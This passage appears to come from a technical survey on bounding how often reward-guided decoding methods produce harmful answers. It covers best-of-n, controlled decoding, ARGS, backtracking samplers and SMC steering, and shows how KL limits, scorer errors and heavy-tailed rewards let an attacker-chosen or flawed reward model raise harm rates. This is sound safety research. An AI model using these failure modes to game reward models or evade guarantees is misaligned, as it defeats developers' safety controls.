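The formula can only overstate the divergence, so it is safe to use as a limit. Papers often plot it against the *win rate*, the chance that a guided answer outscores a fresh base answer, with ties counting as half. Beirami and colleagues prove that best-of-n has a win rate of at most n/(n + 1). Best-of-n draws n base answers, the comparison adds one more, and each of the n + 1 is equally likely to score highest. Best-of-100 can win up to 99% of comparisons. But the same reward model both guides the answers and decides which one wins, so if it scores harmful answers higher, each one counts as a probable win.

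### From a divergence to a harm rate

Let p be the guided harm rate π(B). The KL divergence splits exactly into three parts:

KL(π‖π0) = [ p log(p/ε) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − ε)) ] + p · K₁ + (1 − p) · K₂

K₁ is the KL divergence between the two policies when both are restricted to harmful answers, and K₂ is the same for harmless answers. Neither can be negative, so

p log(p/ε) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − ε)) ≤ KL(π‖π0)

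The left side is the KL divergence between the two harm rates. The bound holds because merging outcomes into groups never increases a KL divergence (the data-processing inequality). The largest p that satisfies the bound is the highest harm rate compatible with a given KL limit. A policy reaches that rate by moving probability from harmless to harmful answers while leaving the proportions within each group unchanged.

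Finding this p exactly takes a numerical solver, but a simpler formula shows how it behaves. The bracketed expression is at least p log(1/ε) − log 2, and therefore

p ≤ (KL + log 2) / log(1/ε)

For the running prompt, log(1/ε) is 9.2. By the exact inequality, a KL limit of 0.01 nats allows a harm rate of up to 0.38%, and a limit of 1 nat allows up to 15.5%. A limit of 9.2 nats allows every answer to be harmful, and Mudgal and colleagues allowed up to 10 nats in their controlled-decoding experiments. Guaranteeing a harm rate of at most 1 in 1,000 requires a limit of 0.0014 nats. Best-of-2, the weakest form of best-of-n that changes the model's behavior, can reach a KL divergence of 0.19 nats.

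Some papers use a cruder conversion. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) uses Pinsker's inequality to bound the change in harm rate by √(KL/2). Above 2 nats this bound exceeds 1 and excludes nothing. Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation distance, and even the exact distance would not help here. By Mroueh's formula it can reach 0.945 for best-of-100, because best-of-100 takes 99% of its output from the top 4.5% of the ranking. The method is designed to move that much probability, and the size of the move does not show whether the top of the ranking is harmful.

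A limit on the *coverage coefficient* C gives a stronger guarantee. C is the average of the density ratio itself over guided outputs, without the logarithm, and equals one plus the chi-squared divergence. To convert it, write the change in harm rate as

π(B) − ε = Σ π0(y) · ( π(y)/π0(y) − 1 ) · ( 1_B(y) − ε )

where 1_B(y) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one. Subtracting ε inside the last factor changes nothing, because the middle factor averages zero under the base model. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average of a product to the square root of the product of the average squares. Here the average squares are C − 1 and ε(1 − ε), so

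π(B) ≤ ε + √( (C − 1) · ε(1 − ε) )

### Three certificates for the same policy

Best-of-100 has a density-ratio cap of 100. Its chi-squared divergence is at most (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), another of Mroueh's bounds, so C is at most about 50. Its KL divergence is at most 3.6 nats. Each number serves as a certificate from which one can compute a highest possible harm rate. On the running prompt, for several values of n, the results are:

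| n | KL limit (nats) | Harm rate allowed by the cap M | Allowed by C | Allowed by KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.02% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.1% | 2.1% | 21% |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1% | 7% | 47% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 10% | 22% | 71% |

All three certificates are correct, but only the cap is close to best-of-100's actual harm rate under the worst reward model, which is 0.995%. The other two are higher because C and KL are averages, and many different policies share the same average. For example, one policy with a KL divergence of 3.6 nats has a harm rate of 47%, because it makes every harmful answer about 4,700 times likelier and every harmless answer about half as likely. Best-of-100 can't produce that policy, but the KL figure alone doesn't rule it out.

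Exponential tilting produces exactly this policy when λR is about 9.1 and the reward model gives harmful answers the top score and harmless answers the bottom score.

A policy with a lower KL divergence can even be more harmful. The policy that reaches the 7% C allows makes harmful answers about 700 times as likely and reduces the probabilities of all harmless ones in proportion. Its KL divergence is only 0.39 nats, about a ninth of best-of-100's, yet it gives harmful answers at least seven times as often.

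The certificates differ by a larger factor as harm gets rarer. If the base model is harmful once in 100 million samples instead of once in 10,000, the rate the cap allows for best-of-100 falls by a factor of 10,000, to 1 in a million. The rate allowed by C falls by a factor of 100, to 7 in 10,000. The rate allowed by KL alone only about halves, from 47% to 23%, because that bound depends on the logarithm of ε.

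The same difficulty arises in statistics. Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*, studied the relative change in a rare event's probability when a model's parameters change. The standard variance-based bound on this change grows like one over the square root of the event's probability, so they call it rather useless. The bound from C scales the same way when divided by ε.

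They turn instead to *Rényi divergences*, a family indexed by an order α. As α approaches 1 the Rényi divergence approaches KL, at α = 2 it equals log C, and as α grows without limit it approaches the log of the smallest valid cap M. For orders above 1, Hölder's inequality, which generalizes Cauchy–Schwarz, gives

π(B) ≤ ( Σ π0(y) · (π(y)/π0(y))^α )^(1/α) · ε^(1 − 1/α)

With Mroueh's bounds for best-of-100, order 4 allows a harm rate of up to 2.2%, and order 10 allows up to 1.3%. A high order therefore protects nearly as well as a cap, which could be useful for methods that exceed any reasonable cap, but only on a few very unlikely answers.

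### When a KL figure is informative

A KL figure is much more informative when the reader also knows how the policy works. For example, when a procedure resamples until an answer passes a reward threshold, its cap M is the average number of draws, which is 1/w if a share w of base answers pass. Beirami and colleagues show that the KL divergence is then log(1/w), which equals log M. At 3.6 nats, the cap is about 37 and the harm rate on the running prompt is at most 0.37%, compared with the 47% that the KL figure alone allows.

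A lemma in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023) gives a general condition of this kind. It requires the log of the density ratio to stay near its average, except with some small probability, and then bounds any event by a multiple of its reference probability plus that small probability. For harm, a similar bound follows from the earlier limit Mε + δ. With M = e^s, the excess δ is at most the probability that a guided output's log ratio exceeds s, so

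π(B) ≤ e^s · ε + (probability that a guided output's log ratio exceeds s)

For best-of-100, the log ratio never exceeds log 100, so setting s = log 100 recovers the cap. For other methods, the additive term is a serious obstacle, because bounding it by 1 in 10,000 through sampling would require examining tens of thousands of guided outputs on a single prompt. *Anchored Decoding* (2026), which presents a method for limiting copyright risk, likewise describes a limit on KL as an average-case guarantee and a limit on the maximum log ratio as a worst-case one.

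A limit on KL divergence also limits how much guidance can raise the average reward. If base rewards have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, Mroueh shows that the increase is at most √(2σ²·KL), where σ² plays the role of the variance. For best-of-100 with normally distributed rewards, this bound is 2.7 standard deviations, close to the true increase of 2.5. Researchers who care about average reward therefore have good reason to report KL, but the same number can mislead readers who use it to judge the risk of rare harm.

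A limit on the mean KL divergence across prompts guarantees even less, because the divergence can be concentrated on a few prompts. A mean of 0.1 nats can come from zero on 99% of prompts and 10 nats on the rest, and 10 nats is enough to make every answer harmful on a prompt like the running example. The guarantee also depends on the reference model. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) warns that a small KL divergence from a model that imitates a trusted policy need not mean a small KL divergence from the trusted policy itself.

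### Catastrophic Goodhart

A harm rate can't exceed 100%, and it returns to ε as the KL divergence goes to zero. The average of an unbounded quantity, such as a reward or a cost, may have no upper limit and may not return to its base value as the divergence goes to zero. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) examine rewards of the form U = V + X, where V is an answer's true utility and X is the reward model's error. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

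Their main theorem concerns *heavy-tailed* quantities, whose chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−ax) as x grows. If the reward is heavy-tailed under the base model, then for any reward level and any positive KL limit, some policy stays within the limit and has an average reward above that level.

The proof constructs such a policy. Choose a high threshold t and raise the total probability of answers scoring above t to c/t, multiplying each one's probability by the same factor. These answers score at least t, so they contribute at least c to the average. The KL divergence is at most roughly

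(c/t) · log( 1 / P0(U > t) )

where P0(U > t) is the base model's probability of a score above t. If the tail were exponential, the logarithm would grow in proportion to t, and this expression would never shrink to zero. With a heavy tail the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so raising the threshold drives the KL divergence to zero. The constant c can be as large as one likes.

A companion theorem shows that if a quantity is light-tailed, a small KL divergence keeps its average close to the base model's. So if the utility V is light-tailed and the error is heavy-tailed, a policy can get an enormous reward while being no more useful than the base model. "Catastrophic" here means that optimization brings no benefit. The result doesn't imply that the policy is worse than the base model. It also shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues note that other policies can also score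 highly, and that the outcome depends on how the optimizer behaves.

If the error X and the true utility V are independent and both light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the average utility of the optimal policy grows without bound as the KL penalty is relaxed. Independence makes this possible. Under exponential tilting, the factor e^(λ(V+X)) equals e^(λV) times e^(λX). When X is independent of V, the second factor averages out, and the policy tilts V exactly as an error-free reward would. If the error were also independent of whether an answer is harmful, guidance with the noisy reward would produce the same harm rate as guidance with the true reward.

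Real errors probably aren't independent of utility, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge, and without independence, light-tailed errors don't guarantee that selecting for reward raises utility. In their counterexample, utility V follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward model makes errors only on answers with utility between −1 and 1. These errors are normal with mean zero and variance 4, so the reward is unbiased at every level of utility. Yet nearly all extremely high scores go to middling answers with large positive errors, because outstanding answers are rarer than large errors. Selecting for very high scores therefore brings average utility back to zero, the same as before selection.

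Two papers from October 2026 find the same effect in best-of-n. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano and Ishibashi, 2026) treats selection as a contest between the highest-scoring correct and incorrect answers. With normally distributed rewards, incorrect answers can win despite a lower average score if their scores vary enough. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that normally distributed errors can make best-of-n worse than random selection if the errors are largest on the worst answers. This pattern is plausible for harmful text, because a well-trained base model rarely gives harmful answers and the reward model may therefore have seen few examples of them.

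### A cost with a heavy tail

Nothing in the proof requires the heavy-tailed quantity to be a reward. It could be the cost c(y) from Taylor's requirement, the damage that an answer does. Suppose the base model's chance of an answer with cost above t is 1/t² for every t above 1, which makes its expected cost 2. A policy raises the probability of answers beyond t to 1/√t and scales down the rest:

| Threshold t | Base probability beyond t | Guided probability beyond t | KL divergence (nats) | Expected cost |
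|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 thousand | 1 in 10^8 | 1 in 100 | 0.13 | about 200 |
| 1 million | 1 in 10^12 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.020 | about 2,000 |
| 100 million | 1 in 10^16 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0027 | about 20,000 |

Each step down the table brings the policy closer to the base model in KL divergence but multiplies the expected damage by ten. No KL limit above zero bounds the expected damage. A density-ratio cap of 10 keeps it at or below 20, ten times the base model's expected damage, however heavy the tail.

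Guidance could produce a policy like those in the table only if the reward model scored the most damaging answers highest. An attacker could arrange that, and a flawed reward model might do it by accident if, for example, it gave higher scores to more detailed dangerous instructions.

A limit on Rényi divergence gives protection between these extremes. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that a limit of any order above 1 keeps the average reward finite for a broad class of heavy tails. The class excludes tails as heavy as 1/t², for which even a chi-squared limit does not guarantee a finite average. For tails within the class, they also bound the average reward of best-of-n by a power of log n.

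They tested the difference in training rather than decoding, by raising a reward model's scores to powers of up to 10 so that extreme scores dominated. With a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, it rose and mostly leveled off. The comparison isn't quite even. All the penalties had the same weight, but Rényi divergence increases with its order, so the higher orders also penalized the same departure from the base model more heavily.

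### How heavy the tails are in practice

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues measured the score distributions of two reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores on random tokens looked approximately normal, as did Starling's scores on the Llama text. The distribution of Starling's scores on random tokens was ambiguous.

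They also searched directly for token sequences with high rewards. The best one they found was so improbable that returning it 1% of the time would have added more than 13 nats of KL divergence, while raising the average reward by less than 0.03. Catastrophic Goodhart instead requires a large increase in reward with little KL divergence.

This is fair evidence that heavy tails were not a practical problem for those two models on ordinary text. But a sample of 16,000 contains little information about events much rarer than 1 in 10,000, and the proof's construction relies on such events. The study also measured the reward rather than its error, and a light-tailed reward only suggests that the error is light-tailed.

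More recent work mostly agrees about ordinary use. Zhang and colleagues write that common open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar kinds of prompts. They found heavier tails when they trained a model, with a KL penalty, to attack a reward model using token sequences that need not make sense as text. Best-of-n draws its candidates from the base model, so they would rarely include such sequences, but methods that search for tokens using the reward model's gradients might find them. Gui and colleagues checked whether true quality declined at high n in real pools of candidates from several domains with checkable answers. Such declines were rare, and all occurred in code generation.

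*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimated reward tails separately for 500 prompts, with 1,024 answers to each, and found tails ranging from light to heavy. The paper scales rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and calls a tail heavy when many answers score near the maximum. A bounded reward can't be heavy-tailed in the sense that catastrophic Goodhart requires, so these results don't contradict the others. Still, the variation between prompts suggests that one tail estimate for a whole reward model may hide prompts that behave differently.

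Tail estimates are also easy to get wrong. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) scored the toxicity of answers from four language models to 30,000 prompts each. The raw scores were probabilities that piled up near 1, which distorted the fit and made the tails appear strongly heavy. After a transformation removed the upper limit, all four tails were light. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to make its tail much heavier, but the difference shrank by a factor of 30 with 30,000 prompts. Zhou points out that Kwa and colleagues did not check whether their estimates were stable across different tail thresholds.

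Of these measurements, the toxicity scores come closest to measuring harm. But they rate how offensive a text is, not how much damage it does, so they don't measure the tail of the damage distribution, which would matter most for an answer that helps someone build a weapon.

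## Guidance applied token by token

Best-of-n and exponential tilting score finished answers, while token-by-token guidance changes the probabilities at every step, so an answer's density ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios. If guidance makes each of 500 tokens 2% more likely, the whole answer becomes about 20,000 times more likely. Whether the ratios compound like this depends mainly on how the method scores unfinished text.

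### Controlled decoding

In controlled decoding, a network predicts the value function V(s), which gives the value of an unfinished answer, or *prefix*, s. Mudgal and colleagues call this network a *prefix scorer*.

There are two ways to train the scorer. In CD-FUDGE, the base model writes complete answers, the reward model scores them, and the network learns to predict the final score from every prefix. Many answers can share a prefix, so the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average of their final scores, which is the prefix's value. CD-Q trains the network so that its score for a prefix matches the average of its scores for all one-token extensions, weighted by their probabilities under the base model. It learns from the reward itself only at the end of an answer. CD-Q can use stored answers from any source, but it needs the base model's next-token probabilities.

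At each step, the method looks for the next-token distribution that maximizes λ times the expected gain in value, minus the KL divergence for that one token. This is the earlier KL-penalized problem with a token in place of an answer, so it has the same kind of solution:

π(z|s) = π0(z|s) · e^(λ V(s,z)) / Z(s)

Here z is a candidate token, V(s,z) is the value after adding it, and Z(s) makes the probabilities sum to one. In practice, the decoder adds λ · V(s,z) to each token's logit. (Value-filtered decoding uses such scores to block tokens instead of reweighting them.)

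A blockwise variant samples K continuations of M tokens each, keeps the one with the highest prefix score, and repeats until the answer ends. It needs far fewer samples than best-of-n for a similar effect. With answer length as the reward, blockwise CD-Q with K = 6 produced answers of about the same length and with the same estimated KL divergence as best-of-50.

Results were weaker for a reward trained on human judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. Token-by-token guidance barely improved on the baselines. Blockwise selection helped substantially but didn't match best-of-n, and smaller blocks generally gave a lower win rate for the same KL divergence. The prefix scorers picked the human-preferred answer in 63% of test pairs, compared with 71% for the reward model they learned from.

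### Why an exact value function preserves the cap

If the scorer is the exact value function of some reward, the density ratio has a cap that does not depend on the answer's length. By definition, the value of a prefix is the base model's average over its one-token extensions:

V(s) = Σ π0(z|s) · V(s,z)

A quantity whose expected next value equals its current value is a *martingale*. The normalizing constant Z(s) is the base model's average of e^(λV(s,z)) over next tokens. By Jensen's inequality, the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, so Z(s) ≥ e^(λV(s)). Therefore

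π(z|s) / π0(z|s) ≤ e^(λ(V(s,z) − V(s)))

Multiplying these ratios along an answer y cancels every intermediate value. The last value is the reward r(y), and the first is the base model's average reward, r̄. This leaves

π(y) / π0(y) ≤ e^(λ(r(y) − r̄)) ≤ e^(λR)

which is the same cap e^(λR) as for exponential tilting of whole answers. The argument doesn't require a good reward. A reward that ranks every harmful answer first still obeys the cap, provided that the scorer forecasts that reward exactly.

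Token-by-token guidance can be safer than tilting whole answers. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that a harmful answer to the running prompt requires four bad choices in a row, each with a 10% probability under the base model. Let the reward be 1 for harmful answers and 0 for harmless ones, with λ = 5. The value starts at 0.0001 and rises to 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 with each bad choice. Guidance hardly changes the probability of a bad first or second choice, but it multiplies that of a bad third choice by 1.5 and that of a bad fourth by 9.4. The resulting harm rate is 0.15%, a tenth of the 1.5% from tilting whole answers at the same strength.

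The difference arises because the methods have different targets. To reproduce whole-answer tilting one token at a time, the decoder must forecast the average of e^(λr) over completions, not the average of r. It then multiplies each token's base probability by this forecast, the *tilted value*. With exact tilted values, the per-token ratios multiply to e^(λr(y))/Z.

Both results depend on the base model the scorer was trained for. Mudgal and colleagues used a prefix scorer with larger base models without retraining it, and it still performed about as well as best-of-n. But a scorer that is a martingale under one model generally isn't one under another, so the cap doesn't transfer to the new model even when the performance does.

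### How scorer errors add up

Suppose every prefix score is within η of the exact value. In the formula for a token's probability, the error can raise the numerator by a factor of e^(λη) and lower the normalizing constant by the same factor. Each token's ratio can therefore grow by e^(2λη), and over T tokens the cap grows by

e^(2ληT)

With λ = 5, η = 0.002 and T = 500, this factor is about 22,000. If the reward ranges from 0 to 1, an error of 0.002 is just 0.2% of the range, but it raises the total cap from 148 to about 3.3 million, which is far too high to guarantee anything on the running prompt.

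When whole answers are scored, a scoring error enters each answer's weight only once. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) shows that a bounded error in the log of an answer's score changes its unnormalized weight by a bounded factor. After normalization, a reward error of 0.002 at λ = 5 changes an answer's probability by at most 2%.

The factor of 22,000 applies to the single answer that the errors favor most, and the effect on the harm rate is much smaller. Let p be the harm rate under guidance with the exact scorer. The Rényi bound from the previous section still applies with the exactly guided policy in place of the base model. It requires the average, under that policy, of the density ratio raised to the power α.

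For one token, the log of this average is zero at α = 0 and at α = 1. Its second derivative is the variance of a quantity with range 2λη, so it is at most (λη)². The log is therefore at most α(α − 1)(λη)²/2 for α above 1, and T tokens contribute at most T times as much. Inserting this into the bound and choosing the best α gives

harm rate ≤ exp( −( √log(1/p) − √D )² ), where D = T(λη)²/2

as long as D is less than log(1/p). For p = 1 in 10,000, λ = 5 and T = 500, the results are:

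| Scorer error η | Growth of the cap, e^(2ληT) | Highest possible harm rate | Harm rate in the example below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 22,000 | 2.5 in 10,000 | 2.4 in 10,000 |
| 0.02 | about 10^43 | 12% | 7% |
| 0.04 | about 10^87 | 100% | 76% |

In the example, an answer consists of 500 choices between two equally likely phrasings, one more alarming than the other. An answer counts as harmful if it uses the alarming phrasing at least 292 times, which happens in about one in 10,000 samples from the base model. The true reward is the same for every answer, but the scorer rates the alarming phrasing η too high and the other η too low.

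A very accurate scorer is therefore tolerable even without the cap, but the margin for error is small. The bound depends on λη√T, so making an answer four times as long has the same effect as doubling the error. In this example, errors of 4% of the reward range can make most answers harmful if they consistently favor harm. A learned scorer probably makes errors at least that large on some prefixes, but errors that point in different directions at different steps partly cancel.

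*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) proves that this kind of accumulation can occur. In its example, the base model picks one of three letters at each step, the reward forbids one of them, and the scorer overrates prefixes ending in a particular permitted letter by a small percentage. The total variation distance between the output distribution and the intended one grows at least in proportion to that percentage times √T, until it levels off.

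In a second example, the scorer's estimates are correct but arrive one token late. Every candidate for the next token therefore gets the same score, so guidance has no effect. A developer who relies on guidance to reduce harm would lose that protection, and the output wouldn't look unusual.

### ARGS and reward models trained on whole answers

*ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) saves the work of training a value function by applying an ordinary reward model directly to unfinished text. At each step, the decoder considers the k likeliest tokens. To the base model's score for each one, it adds w times the reward for the text with that token appended, then picks the token with the highest total. With a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, k = 10 and w = 1.5, this raised the average reward, measured by the same reward model that guided the decoding, by 19.56% over greedy decoding, which always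 picks the likeliest token. GPT-4 judged the guided answers better than or equal to the greedy ones in 64% of cases. As w increased, the average reward eventually fell.

ARGS has no cap comparable to e^(λR) because it always picks the highest-scoring token. This gives one answer a probability of 1 and a density ratio of 1/π0(y), which is extremely large for a long answer. Suppose again that the harm requires four choices with a 10% chance each. Plain greedy decoding takes the 90% token every time and never gives the harmful answer. If the reward model scores the bad token 1.5 points higher at each step, ARGS adds 2.25 to the bad token's score. This slightly exceeds the 2.20 gap in log-probability between the two tokens, so ARGS gives the harmful answer every time.

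Khanov and colleagues also describe a version that samples from the adjusted scores. Sampling limits the ratio for each token but not the product of those ratios, because the partial scores need not form a martingale. If a reward model scores each bad choice one point above the alternative and λ = 5, the chance of a bad choice at each step is 94% instead of 10%, and the harm rate is 79%. With the exact value function, the same strength and one-point range gave a harm rate of 0.15%.

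There is little reason to expect a standard reward model to score partial answers sensibly. In *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove that training on comparisons of complete answers leaves the scores of partial answers undetermined, because the training loss never involves them. For example, a reward model could score every unfinished prefix as zero and still rank complete answers perfectly. Guidance with this model would affect only the last token.

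They propose training on prefixes as well, labeling each prefix as preferred if its complete answer was preferred. On a summarization task, their method reached an average reward of 2.36 under a separate reward model, compared with 1.57 for ARGS and 0.32 for controlled decoding. On dialogue, it beat both methods by smaller margins, but best-of-10 did much better. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) also finds that current reward models choose poor extensions of partial text, and trains a model to score every possible next token at once.

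Training the reward model on prefixes makes partial scores meaningful but doesn't restore the cap. The difference between two prefix scores now reflects how likely one answer is to beat the other in the preference data, but a prefix's score need not equal the average score of the base model's extensions of it. Rashid and colleagues also show that each step of the method samples from a ratio of two different KL-penalized policies, one for each prefix length. The method therefore doesn't target a single policy over whole answers, so the earlier results for tilted policies don't apply to it.

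### Selecting block by block

Blockwise selection has the same problem, and here even an exact value function doesn't solve it. Choosing the best of K continuations makes any block at most K times as likely, given the text before it, so an answer of b blocks becomes at most K^b times as likely. For best-of-4 over 16 blocks, this cap is 4^16, about 4 billion. Best-of-4 over whole answers generates a similar amount of text but has a cap of 4.

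The KL divergence of the blockwise method is at most about 10.2 nats, 16 times the 0.64 nats for a single best-of-4 selection among whole answers. As the previous section showed, 9.2 nats is enough to allow a 100% harm rate on the running prompt.

The actual risk depends on how the harm is spread over the answer. Suppose the base model produces a harmful answer 1 time in 10,000, and best-of-4 selection on each block uses a scorer that always prefers the bad choice. If a single block determines whether the answer is harmful, selection raises the harm rate to at most 4 in 10,000. If harm requires bad choices in four different blocks, each with a 10% chance, the rate rises to 1.4%. If it requires bad choices in all 16 blocks, each with a 56% chance, the rate rises to 55%.

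An exact value function can produce the same 55%. If the reward is 1 for harmful answers and 0 for the rest, every prefix that can still lead to harm has a slightly higher value than one that can't. Best-of-K uses only the ranking, so an early difference of 0.0001 affects the choice as much as a difference of 1. Such small differences barely affect exponential guidance, which is why the martingale argument works for it.

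This also changes how to interpret the efficiency result for controlled decoding. At blocks of 32 tokens, the largest size that Mudgal and colleagues tested, a 256-token answer has eight blocks. With K = 6, the cap is 6^8, or about 1.7 million, compared with 50 for best-of-50. Controlled decoding therefore protects much less against the worst reward, even though the two methods matched on length and on the upper bound for KL divergence.

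### Harm in combinations of steps

Taylor noticed this multiplication in quantilizers. For example, an agent might play two independent games, picking a number between 0 and 1 in each and earning that number as its reward. The base distribution is uniform, and the quantilizer keeps the top 12.5%. If it is applied to each game separately, it picks both numbers from the range 0.875 to 1. Only 1/64 of all pairs have both numbers in that range, so each of those pairs becomes 64 times as likely. If it is applied to the pair as a whole, it picks from all pairs whose sum is at least 1.5. These make up 1/8 of all pairs, so each becomes 8 times as likely. If all the damage comes from pairs with both numbers above 0.875, separate quantilization increases the expected damage 64-fold and joint quantilization only 8-fold.

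If the total damage is the sum of the damage in each game, quantilizing each game separately stays within the 8-fold limit, because each game's expected damage rises at most 8-fold. This would suit harms such as stray rude words if the steps were independent, but in a language model they aren't, because each token changes the context in which the model chooses the next. Guidance can therefore lead to prefixes from which even the unguided base model often writes something harmful.

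Taylor's other example shows how badly the additive assumption can fail. A trading program decides each minute whether to buy or sell one share, and its base distribution is a fair coin toss. Another computer records the decisions as zeros and ones and runs the file as a program after a million decisions. Each decision is no more than twice as likely as under the base distribution, but together they could form a dangerous program.

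Computer code and technical instructions can be harmful in the same way, because each line may be ordinary even when the whole is dangerous. A limit on each step provides little protection against this kind of harm without a limit on the product as well.

### Consistent scorers and backtracking

A consistent scorer can keep errors from compounding. In such a scorer, each prefix's score equals the base-weighted average of its extensions' scores, which makes it the exact value function of some reward, though perhaps not the intended one. For tilted values within a factor κ of the truth, Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the total variation distance from the intended policy is at most T · √(2 log κ) for an inconsistent scorer and √(2 log κ) for a consistent one, plus any sampling error.

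Dividing a second language model's probability for a prefix by the base model's always gives consistent scores. Guidance with this ratio reproduces the second model. But the ratio has no built-in limit, so the second model's harm rate determines the risk.

Backtracking works with inconsistent scores. VGB, the sampler of Rohatgi and colleagues, moves through the tree of possible prefixes by adding or deleting tokens. Let W(s) be the estimated tilted value of the current prefix s. At each step, the sampler stays at s with probability 1/2. Otherwise, it adds token z with probability proportional to π0(z|s) · W(s,z), or deletes the last token with probability proportional to W(s).

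Errors in the intermediate scores W cancel because each connection between a prefix and its extension has the same weight in both directions. Multiplying the weight for adding z by the base probability of s gives π0(s,z) · W(s,z), where π0(s,z) is the base probability of the extended prefix. Multiplying the weight for deleting z by π0(s,z) gives the same number. In the long run, the sampler visits each prefix in proportion to the total weight of its connections. A complete answer y has only one connection, with weight π0(y) · W(y). If the final score W(y) is exactly e^(λr(y)), complete answers appear in the same proportions as under the tilted policy, however inaccurate the intermediate scores are.

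This method restores the whole-answer cap e^(λR) for any reward, plus a sampling error δ that the user can choose. The proof requires the final score to be exact and every intermediate score to be within some constant factor of the true value. The number of moves in a run grows with T² · log(1/δ), so reducing δ from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 only about doubles it. A run may end on an unfinished answer, and the sampler then has to start again. Counting these restarts, the total number of moves grows roughly as T³, or as T² with a modification. A 500-token answer therefore takes hundreds of thousands of moves at best, compared with 500 for ordinary decoding.

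Under the weaker assumption that the intermediate scores are accurate on average, Rohatgi and colleagues prove that VGB rarely gives a typical answer of the tilted policy much less probability than that policy does. This guarantee concerns good answers and does not limit how often VGB gives harmful ones. The paper also shows that no sampler can guarantee even this if the scores are known only to have a small mean squared error, because the scores can be uninformative on a branch that the base model rarely enters but the tilted policy often does.

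The experiments support the theory for small problems. On the three-letter task, with learned scores and answers of 5 to 10 letters, VGB stayed closer to the intended distribution than token-by-token sampling, and its advantage grew with answer length. When a model with half a billion parameters wrote test cases for Python functions, VGB's error in the distribution of test lengths was 70, compared with 92 for token-by-token sampling. None of the experiments measured harm. The experiments also stopped at the first complete answer to save time, which can bias the output and isn't covered by the proof.

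*Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) extends the method to continuous outputs. In a two-dimensional test, larger scorer errors again slowed the sampler but did not change the distribution it approached.

### Sequential Monte Carlo steering

Sequential Monte Carlo, the population method described earlier, can also correct for scorer errors. Researchers call the unfinished answers in its population *particles*. *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (2023) applies the method to language models. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) adds learned forecasts of the final score, so that the particles at each step resemble the beginnings of answers from the target policy.

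With enough particles, a poor forecast doesn't change the target. Each particle's weight is the ratio of its new score to its old one, so the intermediate scores cancel and only the final score remains. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) explains that the choice of forecast affects only the variance of the weights. The best choice is the tilted value, which generally takes too much computation to calculate.

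With few particles, a bad forecast can still cause harm. In the 16-block example, an answer is harmful only if every block goes wrong. If the final score is the same for every answer, the target harm rate is 1 in 10,000. But if the forecast strongly favors bad prefixes, a four-particle sampler that resamples after each block gives a harmful answer about 32% of the time. By the time the neutral final score applies, usually only particles with bad prefixes remain.

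Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, show how many particles are enough. They assume that the target policy makes no token more than A times as likely as the base model does. They also assume that, at every step, the chi-squared divergence between the exact and estimated target distributions over prefixes is at most C. With N particles, the total variation distance from the target is then at most

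√( T² · A · (C + 1) / N )

This requires the forecast to be accurate only on average, unlike VGB's exact-sampling guarantee. But the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of particles, N. For 500 tokens, A = 2 and a perfect forecast, bringing the error bound down to 1 in 10,000 takes 50 trillion particles. Far fewer may be enough in reality, but this bound gives no useful guarantee for the running prompt with any practical number of particles.

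If the forecast is always within a constant factor of the true value, adding an accept-or-restart step makes the error shrink exponentially. The sampler multiplies together the average weights from every step and keeps its output with a probability proportional to this product, up to a ceiling; otherwise it starts again. This discards many of the runs in which the population drifted away from the target.

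Zhu and Lu find that the consistency error, which they call the *Bellman error*, determines whether sampling is tractable. This error is the gap between a prefix's score and the average score of its extensions, weighted by their probability under the base model. If it is at most of order 1/T, the computation that sequential Monte Carlo needs grows only polynomially with length. They also prove that, in general, avoiding exponential computation requires a small Bellman error. The factor e^(2ληT) has the same threshold, since it stays bounded only if η shrinks at least as fast as 1/T. At λ = 5 and 500 tokens, keeping the factor at or below e, about 2.7, requires an error of at most 0.0002.

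More accurate sampling does not always produce better answers. Golowich and colleagues found that sequential Monte Carlo with 32 particles beat best-of-32 on most problems in a mathematics benchmark, but forecasts further from the true value function often led to more correct answers. A developer who tunes such a system for correct answers will therefore not necessarily arrive at a forecast that satisfies the conditions for a safety bound.

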